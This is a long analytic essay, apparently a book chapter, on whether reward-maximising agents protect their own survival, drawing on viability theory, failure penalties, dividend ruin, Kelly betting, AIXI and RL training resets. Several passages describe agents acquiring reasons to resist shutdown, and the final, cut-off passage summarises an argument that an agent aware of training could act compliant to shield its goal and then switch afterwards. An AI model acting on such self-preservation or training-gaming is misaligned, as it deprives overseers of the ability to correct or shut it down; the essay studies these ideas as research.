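A large enough penalty would stop the agent in the maze from jumping into the pit. But the pit is an easy case, because the agent fails as soon as it falls in. An agent can often make its failure certain long before it fails.

### Doomed but still running

Suppose a taxi driver is crossing a desert with a passenger. She has fuel for 30 kilometres, but the nearest petrol station is 50 kilometres away. The car is running well and the meter is on, so she may even be earning more than usual, but she can no longer avoid being stranded.

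Viability theory is the mathematics of systems that must stay within limits. A designer lists the failure states, and the viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever if it acts well. Outside the kernel, every path ends in failure. The driver left the kernel when she passed the last station with too little fuel, although her reward at that moment did not reflect this.

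*A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) gives the example of a toy spaceship with five states. In state 5 it has crashed. In states 1, 2 and 3 it can always avoid crashing, so these states form the viability kernel. In state 4 it hasn't crashed yet but can't avoid it. A ship in state 3 can never get back to states 1 and 2 but is still viable, so an agent can lose many of its options without being doomed.

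For a small model, we can find the kernel with a procedure from *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018). We remove every action that leads straight to failure, then every state that has no actions left, then every action that leads to one of those states, and so on until nothing changes. The kernel is harder to find for larger systems. *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a learned estimate of the kernel for a system with six state variables. Of 1,000 starting points inside the estimated kernel, only 79.2% stayed within the limits for 600 simulated steps.

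### Why some finite penalty is enough

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, ask when penalising failure works as well as forbidding it. They compare two problems. In the constrained problem, the agent may use only policies that never fail, and it looks for the one with the highest return. In the penalised problem, it may use any policy but loses p points when it reaches a failure state. If it fails after t steps, its score is

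return − p × γᵗ

and if it never fails, its score is just the return. Massiani and colleagues prove that above some finite penalty, the two problems have the same solutions. An agent that starts inside the kernel then never leaves it, and it also does as well at its task as any safe agent could.

The proof rests on comparing the two sides of the kernel's boundary:

- A policy that stays inside never pays the penalty, so its return is the same whatever p is.
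- A policy that leaves must fail within some maximum number of steps, which Massiani and colleagues assume exists. The penalty therefore never shrinks to nothing through discounting, and a larger p lowers the score of leaving without limit.
- At some finite p, the best score available outside is so low that leaving is worse than staying, even from the least attractive state inside.

In theory, making the penalty even larger does no harm. The agent never incurs it, so it doesn't affect how the agent ranks the safe policies.

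The proof also requires rewards to have an upper limit, because without one no single penalty would make the pump refuse every possible offer. If a penalty of p comes one step after the pump burns out its motor, then at γ = 0.9 the pump declines an offer of B tanks when p is above (B − 10)/0.9. For an offer of a million tanks, the penalty must be above about 1.1 million. The designer therefore has to know the largest reward the agent could ever be offered.

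Massiani and colleagues calculated the smallest sufficient penalty for a simulated satellite with a thruster. The satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, and γ is 0.6. The answer varies greatly with how the designer rewards the satellite for staying near its proper orbit:

| Reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at the exact equilibrium point, 0 elsewhere | anything above 0 |
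| 1 whenever its distance is about right, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 for moving fast, and a further cost for using the thruster | 136 |

With the first reward, a doomed satellite earns nothing, so even a tiny penalty makes leaving the kernel worse than staying in it. With the second, a doomed satellite can still earn reward while passing through the right distance too fast to stop. The penalty then has to be about a hundred times the reward, partly because this satellite discounts the future heavily. At γ = 0.6, a penalty of 111 that is nine steps away counts as only 1.1 now.

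The designer decides what counts as failure. If only crashes count, the penalty gives the satellite no direct reason to resist being switched off. If being switched off also counts, a large enough penalty would make the satellite give up any available reward to prevent it.

### How delay makes failure cheap

Suppose the pump can run at triple speed and earn 3 per step instead of 1. Its first step at that speed cracks a bearing. The pump can still earn 3 per step for T steps in all, but then the motor seizes, and slowing down doesn't help. When it seizes, the pump pays a penalty p and earns nothing more. The two returns are:

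- Safe: 1/(1 − γ)
- Reckless: 3(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) − pγᵀ

Setting the first above the second and solving for p, we find that the pump stays safe when

p > (2/γᵀ − 3)/(1 − γ)

If the right-hand side is negative, the pump needs no penalty. The last column below gives the penalty required if the pump received it on the same step that cracks the bearing.

| Steps until failure (T) | Penalty at failure, γ = 0.99 | Penalty at failure, γ = 0.9 | Penalty at the crack, γ = 0.9 |
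|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| 20 | none | 134.5 | 16.4 |
| 100 | 246 | about 753,000 | 20.0 |

At γ = 0.9 and T = 20, the reckless pump earns 26.4 before the penalty and the safe one earns 10, so the penalty has to take away 16.4. Because the failure is 20 steps away, where each point counts for only 0.12, this requires a penalty of 134.5. If failure takes longer, the advantage of recklessness hardly grows, because it can't exceed 20, but the required penalty keeps growing by about a ninth for each further step of delay.

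At γ = 0.99, a safe future is worth 100, compared with about 55 for twenty reckless steps. Losing that future is enough of a deterrent, so the pump needs no penalty unless the bearing lasts more than 40 reckless steps.

A penalty that prevents quick failures can therefore be far too small to prevent slow ones. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 protects the pump if the cracked bearing lasts six steps, but not if it lasts seven. Someone who tested the pump only on quick failures would see it avoid them, and might not expect it to ruin itself slowly for the same reward.

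Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a matching rule. Their example is a car that is moving too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian, even if it brakes immediately. They charge the agent C at every step after a failure, for ever, and prove that it stays safe if

C > (highest reward − lowest reward)/γᴴ − highest reward

where H is the longest that a doomed agent can go before failing. For the pump this is 2/γᵀ − 3. A charge of C per step for ever is worth C/(1 − γ), so the rule gives exactly the threshold we found. Its practical advantage is that an engineer doesn't have to know which states are doomed, only how long a doomed agent can last.

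The last column of the table suggests that penalising the crack would be a better remedy than imposing a huge penalty for the seized motor. Massiani and colleagues recommend that, in general, when one doomed state leads to another, the penalty should apply to the first. However, this requires a sensor that can detect the crack.

Making the agent more patient is less reliable. Massiani and colleagues describe a robot on a shelf that loses 1 point per second until it reaches the safe end, but gains 1 point per second while falling off the edge. Suppose it is at the edge, the safe end is five seconds away and a fall lasts one second. If the robot is so short-sighted that a reward a quarter of a second away is worth only 37% of an immediate one, their formula gives a penalty of 27 for falling to make it choose safety. If rewards take a full second to shrink that much, a penalty of 4.4 is enough.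 But the required penalty rises again towards 6 for an extremely patient robot, because it gives almost full weight to the points it would lose on the way to safety.

### Where the guarantee stops

Massiani and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result. They expect the theorem to extend to agents that can stay safe despite random disturbances. If no policy is completely safe, however, they expect penalties to make behaviour worse.

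We can see why with the pump. Suppose it has a 1% chance of breaking down after each step it runs and a 0.5% chance after each step it stands idle, with γ = 0.99. If a breakdown costs more than about 302, the pump does best to stand idle for ever, and it moves no water. It will still break down eventually. (Random losses can also ruin a reward maximiser that faces no penalty at all.)

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, use a weaker definition of safety that allows for chance. A safe policy is one that makes failure as unlikely as possible. For tasks that always end, without discounting, they calculate a sufficient penalty of

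(highest reward − lowest reward) × D/C

D is the longest an agent can expect to take to finish, and C measures how much its choices affect the chance of finishing safely. With rewards from −0.1 to 1, a D of 100 and a C of 0.5, the penalty is 220. C falls and the penalty grows as outcomes depend more on luck.

Penalties are also a poor way to get an agent to accept a small risk. In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, a designer is willing to let the agent take a fatal but rewarding action 10% of the time. The agent always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, all frequencies are equally good, so the agent has no reason to choose the designer's 10%.

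The theorem describes the best policy, which a trained agent may not find. A neural network uses the same weights to estimate the values of many states, so a huge penalty outside the kernel can distort estimates inside it. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is enough in that case, and warn that very large ones can lead to poor exploration. In a small grid with a lava pit, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that low penalties led agents to learn unsafe routes and high penalties slowed learning. So it makes sense to use a penalty only somewhat above the minimum, although the designer usually can't calculate it.

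Many training methods also reward an agent for keeping its choices somewhat random, which helps it explore. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove that no finite penalty is then completely safe, because every action keeps some probability of being chosen. A larger penalty can make fatal actions as rare as we like, and if the agent always takes its most probable action, a finite penalty is again enough. They also found that the reward for randomness keeps the agent away from states where most actions are fatal, since those leave it little room to vary its behaviour. In one experiment, they rewarded a pendulum for leaning at 40°, an angle from which its motor was too weak to recover. With a penalty of 90 for falling past 90°, it leaned towards the target but stayed where it could recover, and a stronger reward for randomness kept it closer to upright.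 The same method sometimes taught the one-legged robot Hopper to stand still instead of hopping.

### Rewarding an agent for staying in good condition

Instead of penalising failure, a designer can build the agent's condition into its reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose that animals do something like this. An animal has a setpoint for each variable that its body regulates, such as temperature or blood sugar. Its drive D is a measure of how far these variables are from their setpoints, and its reward at each step is the reduction in drive:

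rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

Food is therefore rewarding to a hungry animal and unpleasant to one that is already too full. Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising this reward is equivalent to keeping deviations small, provided that the animal discounts the future. If we add up the discounted rewards and collect the terms, we get

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, its drive at the start, so when γ is below 1 it gets the highest return by minimising the discounted sum of its later drives.

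Without discounting, the equivalence disappears. Suppose a robot's battery is 4 units below its setpoint. It can recharge in two steps, with its drive going from 4 to 2 to 0, or let the battery run down first, with its drive going from 4 to 8 to 4 to 0. At γ = 1 both routes have a return of 4, because the robot later recovers what it loses on the detour. At γ = 0.9 the direct route has a return of 3.8 and the detour 2.84. Discounting weakened the case for survival in the pump example by making the future count for less, but here it gives the robot its reason to avoid running low.

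An agent of this kind can also learn to act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin cite an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. The drop gradually disappeared over eight days. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal, which suggests that they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent with the drive-based reward learned the same response.

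In another simulation, an agent that started 30 units from its setpoint never went more than 40 units away in a million steps. To get further, it would have had to move in the wrong direction many times in a row, and each of those steps was penalised. This result is reassuring only where danger builds up gradually, because an agent would receive no such warnings before a single fatal action.

The reward gives the agent a reason to keep the variables on the designer's list near their setpoints, but not necessarily to keep itself running. Keramati and Gutkin's proof covers only paths that end at the setpoint, so it excludes paths that end in death. Suppose a robot's battery alternates between full and 1 unit below full, and being switched off counts as 0. At γ = 0.9, the robot's return from a full battery is −1 + 0.9 − 0.81 + …, or about −0.53, so it has a reason to welcome shutdown. From 1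 unit below full, the signs are reversed and the return is about 0.53, so it has a reason to resist shutdown.

An extra short-term reward can also pull the agent away from its setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a bonus for each portion to the reward from reducing drive. The simulated animal keeps eating past its setpoint and settles at a higher level. If the drive is the square of the deviation, a bonus of T for a portion of size K has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K). With T = 10 and K = 1, that is an increase of 5 units. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that animals sometimes sacrifice their own stability for their young, and that the theory doesn't yet cover rewards such as company or novelty.

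### Rewarding an agent for keeping its options open

Homeostasis requires someone, or evolution, to choose the right variables. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed a measure that works for any agent with sensors and a means of acting. They call it empowerment, and define it as the most information that an agent's next n actions could convey to its own sensors:

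empowerment = max I(actions over n steps; sensor reading after n steps)

I is mutual information, which here measures in bits how much the sensor reading reveals about the actions. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If the actions fully determine the reading, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about. An agent on an open grid that can step in four directions or stay put can reach 61 different squares in five steps, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. Near a box that it can see and push, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because it can also decide where the box ends up.

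A dead agent has zero empowerment, because all its actions lead to the same reading and log₂ 1 is 0. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv suggest in *Empowerment* that such a measure could help animals survive where adaptation would otherwise depend mainly on deaths. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) reports a toy model in which the viability kernel and the agent's empowerment collapse together as noise increases and repairs require more resources. However, the model measures empowerment only inside the kernel, so some of this agreement is built in.

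An agent with more control is also not necessarily more viable. An agent in a perfectly safe room where its actions change nothing has an empowerment of 0, while an agent on a ledge whose only choice is whether to fall has 1 bit, because dying is one of the outcomes it can bring about.

Delayed failure is a problem here too. A pump with a cracked bearing that will last 20 steps can do everything a healthy pump can for the next five, so its five-step empowerment is just as high. Looking 20 steps ahead would reveal the damage, but even with five possible actions at each step, there are about 95 trillion sequences to consider.

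Empowerment also leaves out the agent's task, since its formula contains no goal, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out. It measures what an agent could do, so a robot that maximised only empowerment might go to the best-connected square of a maze and stay there, even if its task was to fetch something.

Klyubin and colleagues summarise their principle as keeping one's options open, "everything else being equal". That is enough to choose between actions with equal rewards, but the pump's actions have different rewards, so its designer would have to decide how many tanks of reward a bit of empowerment is worth. Suppose a working pump has 1 bit of empowerment, a burnt-out one has none, and the designer adds 1 tank of reward per bit at each step. At γ = 0.9, the offer needed to make the pump burn out its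 motor rises from 10 tanks to 19, the same as with a survival bonus of 1 tank per step.

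## Reward maximisers that are certain to go bankrupt

Some reward maximisers ruin themselves even without the kind of offer that leads the pump to burn out its motor. They need a reserve, such as cash or fuel, to stay in operation, but they get no reward for it until they spend it. If their income is uncertain, the reserve that maximises their return can be so small that they are certain to run out eventually.

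### De Finetti's dividend problem

The best-known case comes from insurance. An insurer collects premiums, pays claims and closes if its surplus runs out. Albrecher and Thonhauser explain in *Optimality Results for Dividend Problems in Insurance* that early work on the standard model concentrated on the probability of ruin. But in that model, an insurer that avoids ruin accumulates surplus without limit, which is unrealistic. In 1957 Bruno de Finetti proposed judging an insurer by the discounted sum of the dividends it pays before ruin. This sum is a return in the usual sense, with dividends as the reward and ruin as an absorbing state worth 0.

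De Finetti's company gains or loses 1 at each step. Suppose it gains with probability 0.6, loses with probability 0.4, starts with 5 and closes when it reaches 0. The chance that it ever falls one unit below its present level is 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds, and it has to do that five times to be ruined. If it never pays a dividend, its chance of surviving for ever is therefore

1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.87

But then its return is 0, because its shareholders never receive anything.

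De Finetti proved that the best plan is a barrier, where the company pays out everything above a certain level and nothing below it. At γ = 0.975, the best level for this company is 5. The first unit of reserve adds about 2.4 to its return, since the company would have to close without it. The fifth adds only 1.02, because the company will seldom need it. Holding a sixth for another step would add about 0.98, while paying it out adds 1, so the company pays it out.

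The reserve now never rises above 5, so the company is never more than five losses from ruin. The chance that any given five steps are all losses is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so a run of five losses will eventually happen. A mixture of gains and losses can also use up the reserve, and starting from 5, ruin takes 74 steps on average.

A more patient company holds a larger reserve and lasts much longer:

| γ | Best barrier | Average number of steps from the barrier to ruin |
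|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.975 | 5 | 74 |
| 0.99 | 9 | 517 |
| 0.999 | 21 | about 74,700 |

Ruin is certain in every row, but ruin after 2.5 steps is very different in practice from ruin after 74,700. The company with γ = 0.999 gives almost no weight to anything 74,700 steps away, so it doesn't give up earlier reward to prevent ruin then.

Preventing bankruptcy might cost surprisingly little. *Optimal Dividend Payment in De Finetti Models* (2020) considers a company that gains 1 with probability 0.7, starts with 4, closes when it falls below 0 and discounts by 3% a step. By the paper's formula, the best barrier gives a return of 13.10 but makes ruin certain. The paper also describes a plan in which the barrier gradually rises, which reduces the chance of ever being ruined to 20% and gives a return of 12.82. An 80% chance of surviving for ever therefore costs about 2% of the return,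 but a company that cares only about its return would still choose the first plan.

A reward for staying open doesn't prevent eventual ruin either. Hernández and Junca (2018), in *Optimal dividend payments under a time of ruin constraint*, require an insurer to last for a minimum time, measured as a discounted average. To find the best plan, they add a fixed reward for each unit of time before ruin, like the alive bonus for walking robots. A larger bonus raises the barrier, but any finite bonus gives a finite barrier, so ruin remains certain.

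### Why the survivors are mostly not maximisers

*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) concludes that firms that maximise profit are certain to go bankrupt eventually. Economists have often assumed the opposite, that competition eliminates firms that don't maximise profit. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that we can therefore treat firms as profit maximisers even if their managers never do the calculation.

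In Dutta and Radner's model, an entrepreneur raises money from investors and then runs a firm whose earnings fluctuate at random around an average. At each moment the entrepreneur chooses how much to withdraw and which available combination of average earnings and risk to take. The firm fails when its capital reaches zero. They define profit as expected discounted withdrawals rather than earnings, because a firm that maximised earnings would never withdraw anything, and its investors would never get a return.

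They assume that every available choice carries some risk and that extra capital brings diminishing returns. They then prove that a profit-maximising entrepreneur uses a barrier, as in de Finetti's problem, and that the expected time to failure is finite however much capital the firm starts with.

The maximiser's choice of risk depends on the firm's capital. At the barrier, it picks the option with the highest average earnings, even if that option is very risky. Near zero capital, it picks the option with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance, as would an entrepreneur who cared only about survival. An observer who saw the firm only in a crisis could easily conclude that survival was its main goal.

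Many other policies give a firm some chance of lasting for ever. One is to withdraw money at a constant rate below average earnings. If average earnings are m, withdrawals w, variance s and starting capital y, the chance of surviving for ever is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s)

A firm that starts with a capital of 5 and withdraws half its average earnings has a 65% chance of surviving forever, if its earnings have the same average and variance as those of the company that wins 60% of the time. At γ = 0.975, its discounted return is at most 4, compared with about 7.5 for the company with a barrier of 5, so the maximiser isn't making a mistake by its own standard.

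A firm of this kind still has to attract investors, who want the highest return they can get. Dutta and Radner argue that it can do so if it is more productive than other firms. If investors can get 5% elsewhere and a firm could earn them 8%, its entrepreneur can give them 5% and use the rest to build up a reserve.

New firms also keep arriving. Suppose that 100 start up each year: 90 maximisers, which last 50 years on average, and 10 firms that will never fail. The number of maximisers settles at around 90 × 50, or 4,500, while the number of permanent firms grows by 10 a year. The two groups are equal in number after about 450 years, and after 10,000 years about 96% of firms are permanent. Dutta and Radner prove that the maximisers' share falls to zero in the long run, though the decline can be very slow.

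In the model, no firm becomes more cautious with age, but nearly all old firms are cautious because the others have gone bankrupt. Inferring what agents want from only those that survive can therefore be misleading.

### When selection would favour maximisers

Dutta and Radner identify one case in which Friedman's argument works. If anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, no investor would accept less than the highest possible return, and investors would fund only maximisers. But if copying takes any time at all, some cautious firms still get funded in the meantime.

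Refinancing and takeovers could also affect which firms survive. Investors might rescue a maximiser every time it runs out of money, so that it survives through infinitely many rescues. If each rescue cost more than the last, the investors would eventually stop. Takeovers threaten cautious firms, because a buyer can profit by acquiring a firm that has piled up too much cash and paying the cash out. Dutta and Radner acknowledge that cheap takeovers could limit such hoarding.

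Other models are more favourable to Friedman's view. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), Blume and Easley find that market selection favours profit-maximising firms, although the long-run outcome differs from what standard equilibrium models predict. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), they study consumers in complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event. They find that a consumer's survival in these markets depends only on patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. According to Norman, this implies that, under certain conditions, correct beliefs eventually dominate the economy if everyone is equally patient and at least one person has rational expectations.

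I think these results conflict less than they seem to. In a complete market, a firm could insure itself against a run of losses, whereas Dutta and Radner's entrepreneur has only the reserve. Blume and Easley show that the selection result can fail when markets are incomplete. It also matters whether we count firms or money. Dutta and Radner mention an earlier model of competition in which survival-minded firms come to outnumber maximisers, but the few remaining maximisers hold most of the wealth.

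### People who hoard

*Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* (Oprea, 2014) turned Dutta and Radner's model into a laboratory game. Each player had a cash account of 40 units that moved up or down by a fixed amount at every tick, five times a second, with rises slightly more likely than falls. Before each round, the player set a threshold. The computer withdrew any cash above it, and only withdrawals counted towards the player's pay. If the account ran out, the player was bankrupt for the rest of the round but kept what they had withdrawn. At every tick there was also a small chance that the round would end and any cash still in the account would be lost, which works like a discount factor.

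Oprea's main experiment compared settings in which the most profitable threshold usually avoided bankruptcy with settings in which it usually led to bankruptcy. In the second kind, the best threshold was 7 and the account survived only 15% of the time. Players moved decisively towards the best threshold in the first kind, but in the second they kept far too much cash in their accounts, even as they gained experience.

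In an additional experiment, the best threshold was 10.84, at which 33% of accounts survived. Eleven people managed one account each, and 23 others managed four at once, which gave them four times as much feedback. In the last tenth of the 50 rounds, the median threshold was 24.5 for people with one account and 23 for those with four. I calculate that raising the threshold from 10.84 to 24.5 increases an account's chance of surviving the round from 33% to about 77%, but reduces average withdrawals from about 42 units to 35.

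Ordinary risk aversion can't explain this. Cash in the account was at risk and withdrawn cash was safe, so an extremely cautious player would have deliberately gone bankrupt by withdrawing all 40 units immediately. Boredom is another possible explanation, since a bankrupt player has nothing to do until the next round. Oprea guarded against this in the main design by having players choose the threshold in advance, so that survivors had nothing to do either. Oprea concludes that people have a bias towards survival, perhaps because they mistakenly associate surviving with earning.

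The hoarding persisted across different settings and with a lot of practice, so it is good evidence of a bias in people. It provides little direct evidence about machines, but it counts against the idea that a better reasoner will always protect itself more, because the players who hoarded in this game could have earned more only by surviving less often.

### Betting everything at good odds

A maximiser might ruin itself even without discounting future reward. Suppose a bettor plays 20 rounds, and in each she can stake any part of her money on a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time. She wins an amount equal to her stake if it lands heads and loses the stake if it lands tails. She cares only about her expected wealth at the end.

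Each unit she stakes returns 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 units, on average. Staking everything in every round therefore gives the highest expected wealth, which grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. But she keeps any money only if she wins all 20 rounds, which has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 4 in 100,000. If she wins them all, she has more than a million times what she started with.

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed maximising the long-run growth rate instead. If the bettor always stakes a fraction f of her wealth, the average growth in its logarithm per round is

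g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

This is highest at f = 0.2, so the Kelly stake is 20%. Above about 39%, g is negative and the bettor's wealth shrinks in the long run, even though every bet is in her favour. For someone who starts with 1 unit, the two strategies compare as follows after 20 rounds:

| | Stake everything | Stake 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Average wealth | 38.3 | 2.19 |
| Median wealth | 0 | 1.50 |
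| Chance of having any money left | 0.004% | 100% |

People have argued for decades about which aim is right. Supporters of Kelly's rule point out that, over enough rounds, a bettor who uses it will almost certainly end up ahead of one who always stakes any other fixed fraction. The average of 38.3 comes entirely from about one bettor in 27,000, and the rest have nothing. The economist Paul Samuelson replied that a bettor can be almost certain to end up ahead and still not get what they want. Kelly's rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and someone who values money differently has no reason to follow it.

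Samuelson's reply seems right to me as a point about rational choice. Suppose 100,000 bettors, each with 1 unit and a separate coin, agree to share their winnings. Their expected total is about 3.8 million units if they all stake everything, compared with about 219,000 if they all use the Kelly stake. Staking everything carries a roughly 3% chance that they all lose everything, but that risk is worth taking if they care only about the expected total. A software agent with many copies could similarly accept the loss of nearly all of them if it cared about their combined reward and the copies faced independent risks.

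However, the Kelly bettor is more likely to still be playing later, so selection can favour Kelly's rule even if nobody has a reason to adopt it. Dutta and Radner found the same difference between surviving and maximising among firms.

The bettor's recklessness also depends on each extra unit of wealth being worth as much to her as the last. Suppose instead that she has 5 units, needs exactly 10, and has no deadline. Staking everything once succeeds 60% of the time, while staking 1 unit at a time succeeds 88% of the time. The odds of each bet and her skill haven't changed, but she now has a good reason to protect her money because she no longer gains anything from a huge win.

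### What foresight adds

The instrumental convergence thesis predicts that capable agents will value survival as a means to their goals, and de Finetti's company does. At γ = 0.975, it holds back 5 units that it could pay out immediately, only because staying open lets it pay more later. But valuing survival for this reason doesn't mean it will hold back enough to survive. The company already knows the exact odds and plans perfectly over an endless future, so making it more intelligent without changing its options or its goal would leave the barrier at 5.

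Patience makes much more difference than intelligence here, because a more patient company will give up more immediate reward to survive. Even so, the company isn't safe at any γ below 1, and the bettor stakes everything even without discounting. A penalty for ruin would also raise the barrier, but too large a penalty might leave the company idle, like the pump.

Greater ability could still lead to self-preservation by giving the company better options. Its income averages 0.2 a step. If it found a risk-free way to receive exactly 0.2 at every step, it could pay out its 5 units immediately and still stay open for ever. Its return at γ = 0.975 would rise from about 7.5 to 12.8, so it would give up as much as 5.3 units of return to make the change. Dutta and Radner's theorem excludes this by assuming that no choice is free of risk. That assumption is the one most worth questioning for a very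 capable agent, which might find protection that sacrifices little reward and that a less capable agent would miss.

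## What training teaches an agent about its own survival

De Finetti's company knows the exact odds of each gain and loss. A trained agent usually has to learn what could end its operation, and its evidence is poor because a fatal event would also stop the learning. All the pump's data about its motor comes from steps on which the motor hasn't burnt out.

### A learner that has always survived

This affects even an ideal learner. AIXI, the mathematical agent whose missing probability can stand for the chance of death, starts with a weight on every environment it considers possible and adjusts these weights as it receives percepts. Suppose the true environment μ is sometimes fatal. We can construct a safe twin of μ by scaling up the probabilities of the percepts until they add up to 1, so that nothing is left over for death. Martin and colleagues prove in their Theorem 10 that the ratio

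(weight on μ) / (weight on its safe twin)

never rises, whatever the agent lives through. It falls whenever the agent survives a step on which it could have died, since survival was certain in the twin and only probable in μ. The one event that would count in favour of μ is the agent's death, and the agent can't learn from that.

If the pump has a 1% hazard per step and a discount factor of 0.99, and it starts with even odds between a 1% hazard and none, then after it survives n steps the odds of a 1% hazard against none are 0.99ⁿ to 1.

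| Steps survived | Belief that the hazard is 1% | Estimated risk at the next step | Most it would pay to remove any hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5% | 24.9 tanks |
| 100 | 27% | 0.27% | 13.3 tanks |
| 500 | 0.65% | 0.007% | 0.3 tanks |

The real hazard is 1% throughout, so removing it is always worth 49.75 tanks. Out of 100,000 such pumps, about 657 reach step 500. Each of them estimates its risk of breaking down at the next step at less than one in 10,000, but six or seven of them break down at that step. Experience also raises the pump's estimate of the value of its future, from about 75 tanks to nearly 100. It therefore takes a larger reward to get the pump to burn out its motor, but the pump gives up less reward to protect itself because its estimate of the danger has fallen.

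Theorem 11 describes the limit. If L(t) is AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at step t, given the actions it actually takes, then with probability 1

L(t) → 0 as t → ∞

whatever the true risk. The proof needs a computable environment and AIXI's own starting weights, which favour simple environments. Under a constant hazard no machine lasts for ever, so in practice the steady drift in Theorem 10 matters more than the limit.

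The result covers only risks the agent has taken. An agent that keeps taking a risk and surviving stops believing that it is deadly, but an agent that avoids the risk from the start can keep that belief. Martin and colleagues describe an environment with two actions, one safe and the other a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its experience fits this environment and an otherwise identical one where jumping is harmless equally well, and it can go on believing that a jump would kill it.

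People avoid this problem partly by watching what kills others. Watching other machines break down wouldn't solve it for AIXI in the long run, because a world where other machines break down and AIXI never does fits its history better than a world where all of them can. A more ordinary learner might do better if its designers built in the assumption that it resembles the machines that broke.

### Disasters that networks forget

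Most training takes place in simulation or in bounded tasks, where learning continues after the agent dies. The algorithm records a low score, resets the environment and runs another attempt. It can repeat this as often as needed, but the difficulty is retaining what it learned from earlier deaths.

Lipton and colleagues described this problem in 2016, in work on deep Q-networks, the neural networks that had recently learned to play Atari games. As such a network improves, it runs into disasters less often, and the recent experience it trains on becomes mostly safe play. Because the network uses the same weights to evaluate dangerous and safe situations, further training on the safe ones can make its estimates of the dangerous ones less accurate. It then repeats the old mistake, learns again to avoid it, and eventually forgets again. Lipton and colleagues trained a second network to recognise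 states close to a disaster and subtracted its output from the reward, so that the penalty came before the failure, as it would with a penalty on the pump's cracked bearing.

These were small networks, and ten years later the result is mainly of historical interest. But it shows that a network may sacrifice future reward for a small immediate one because its estimate of the danger has decayed, which is a separate cause from its goals or patience.

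### What stops at the reset

An episode is one bounded run in training, after which the environment resets. For a language model, this might be a single coding task, from the user's request to the final score. The reward for an episode can depend on anything the model does before the reset, but it normally doesn't depend on anything that happens afterwards.

Suppose we train the pump in episodes of 1,000 steps and give it a new motor at the start of each. On the last step, it can put one tank's worth of effort into cooling the motor so that it will still work in the next episode. This lowers its score and gains it nothing, because the next episode starts with a new motor, so training will discourage the habit. If cooling the motor didn't lower the score, training would have no direct effect on the habit.

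The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula that makes this more precise. It concerns GRPO, a method in which a model attempts the same task several times and the algorithm reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. For each batch, a behaviour gains log-weight of

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is its average advantage (how far those attempts score above the group's mean, in standard deviations), and κη is a constant of the training recipe. If the behaviour scores g standard deviations above the alternatives, then Ā is (1 − π)g, so the gain is proportional to

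g × π(1 − π)

Cooling the motor for tomorrow has a negative g if it lowers today's reward at all, and a g of 0 if it leaves that reward unchanged. The other factor depends on how common the behaviour already is. For the same g, a behaviour that appears in half of all attempts gains about 250 times as much per batch as one that appears in one attempt in a thousand.

The report's developers found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning predicts its later behaviour relevant to alignment, but that reinforcement learning can dramatically change how often that behaviour occurs. They got better predictions by combining how often a behaviour occurred at the start with its advantage under the reward. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about people and machines that try to stay alive, so it may show some self-protective behaviour before reinforcement learning begins.

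A pump that learns to check its bearings because failures within an episode reduce its reward may also keep the habit on the last step, when the check no longer affects the reward. And as with Hopper, an algorithm that estimates the reward beyond a cutoff can use short runs to train an agent to keep going for longer. So the reset removes the direct reward for lasting longer, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will ignore what happens afterward.

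### Goals that reach past the reset

An agent might learn a goal that extends further into the future than its training did. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) suggest that this could happen because the broader goal is simpler: "follow instructions" may be easier for a network to represent than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". Their example of a goal generalizing beyond its training is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. But generalizing from one language to another is very different from generalizing from an hour to a decade, so the example supports the possibility of such goals more than their likelihood.

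Ngo and colleagues then compare two agents that both have a goal their designers didn't intend. The designers reward a different action from the one that goal favours.

- The short-sighted agent does what its own goal favours now. It scores badly, and training changes it until it takes the rewarded action.
- The far-sighted agent knows it is in training. It takes the rewarded action throughout, so training has less reason to alter its goal, and switches to its preferred action after training ends.

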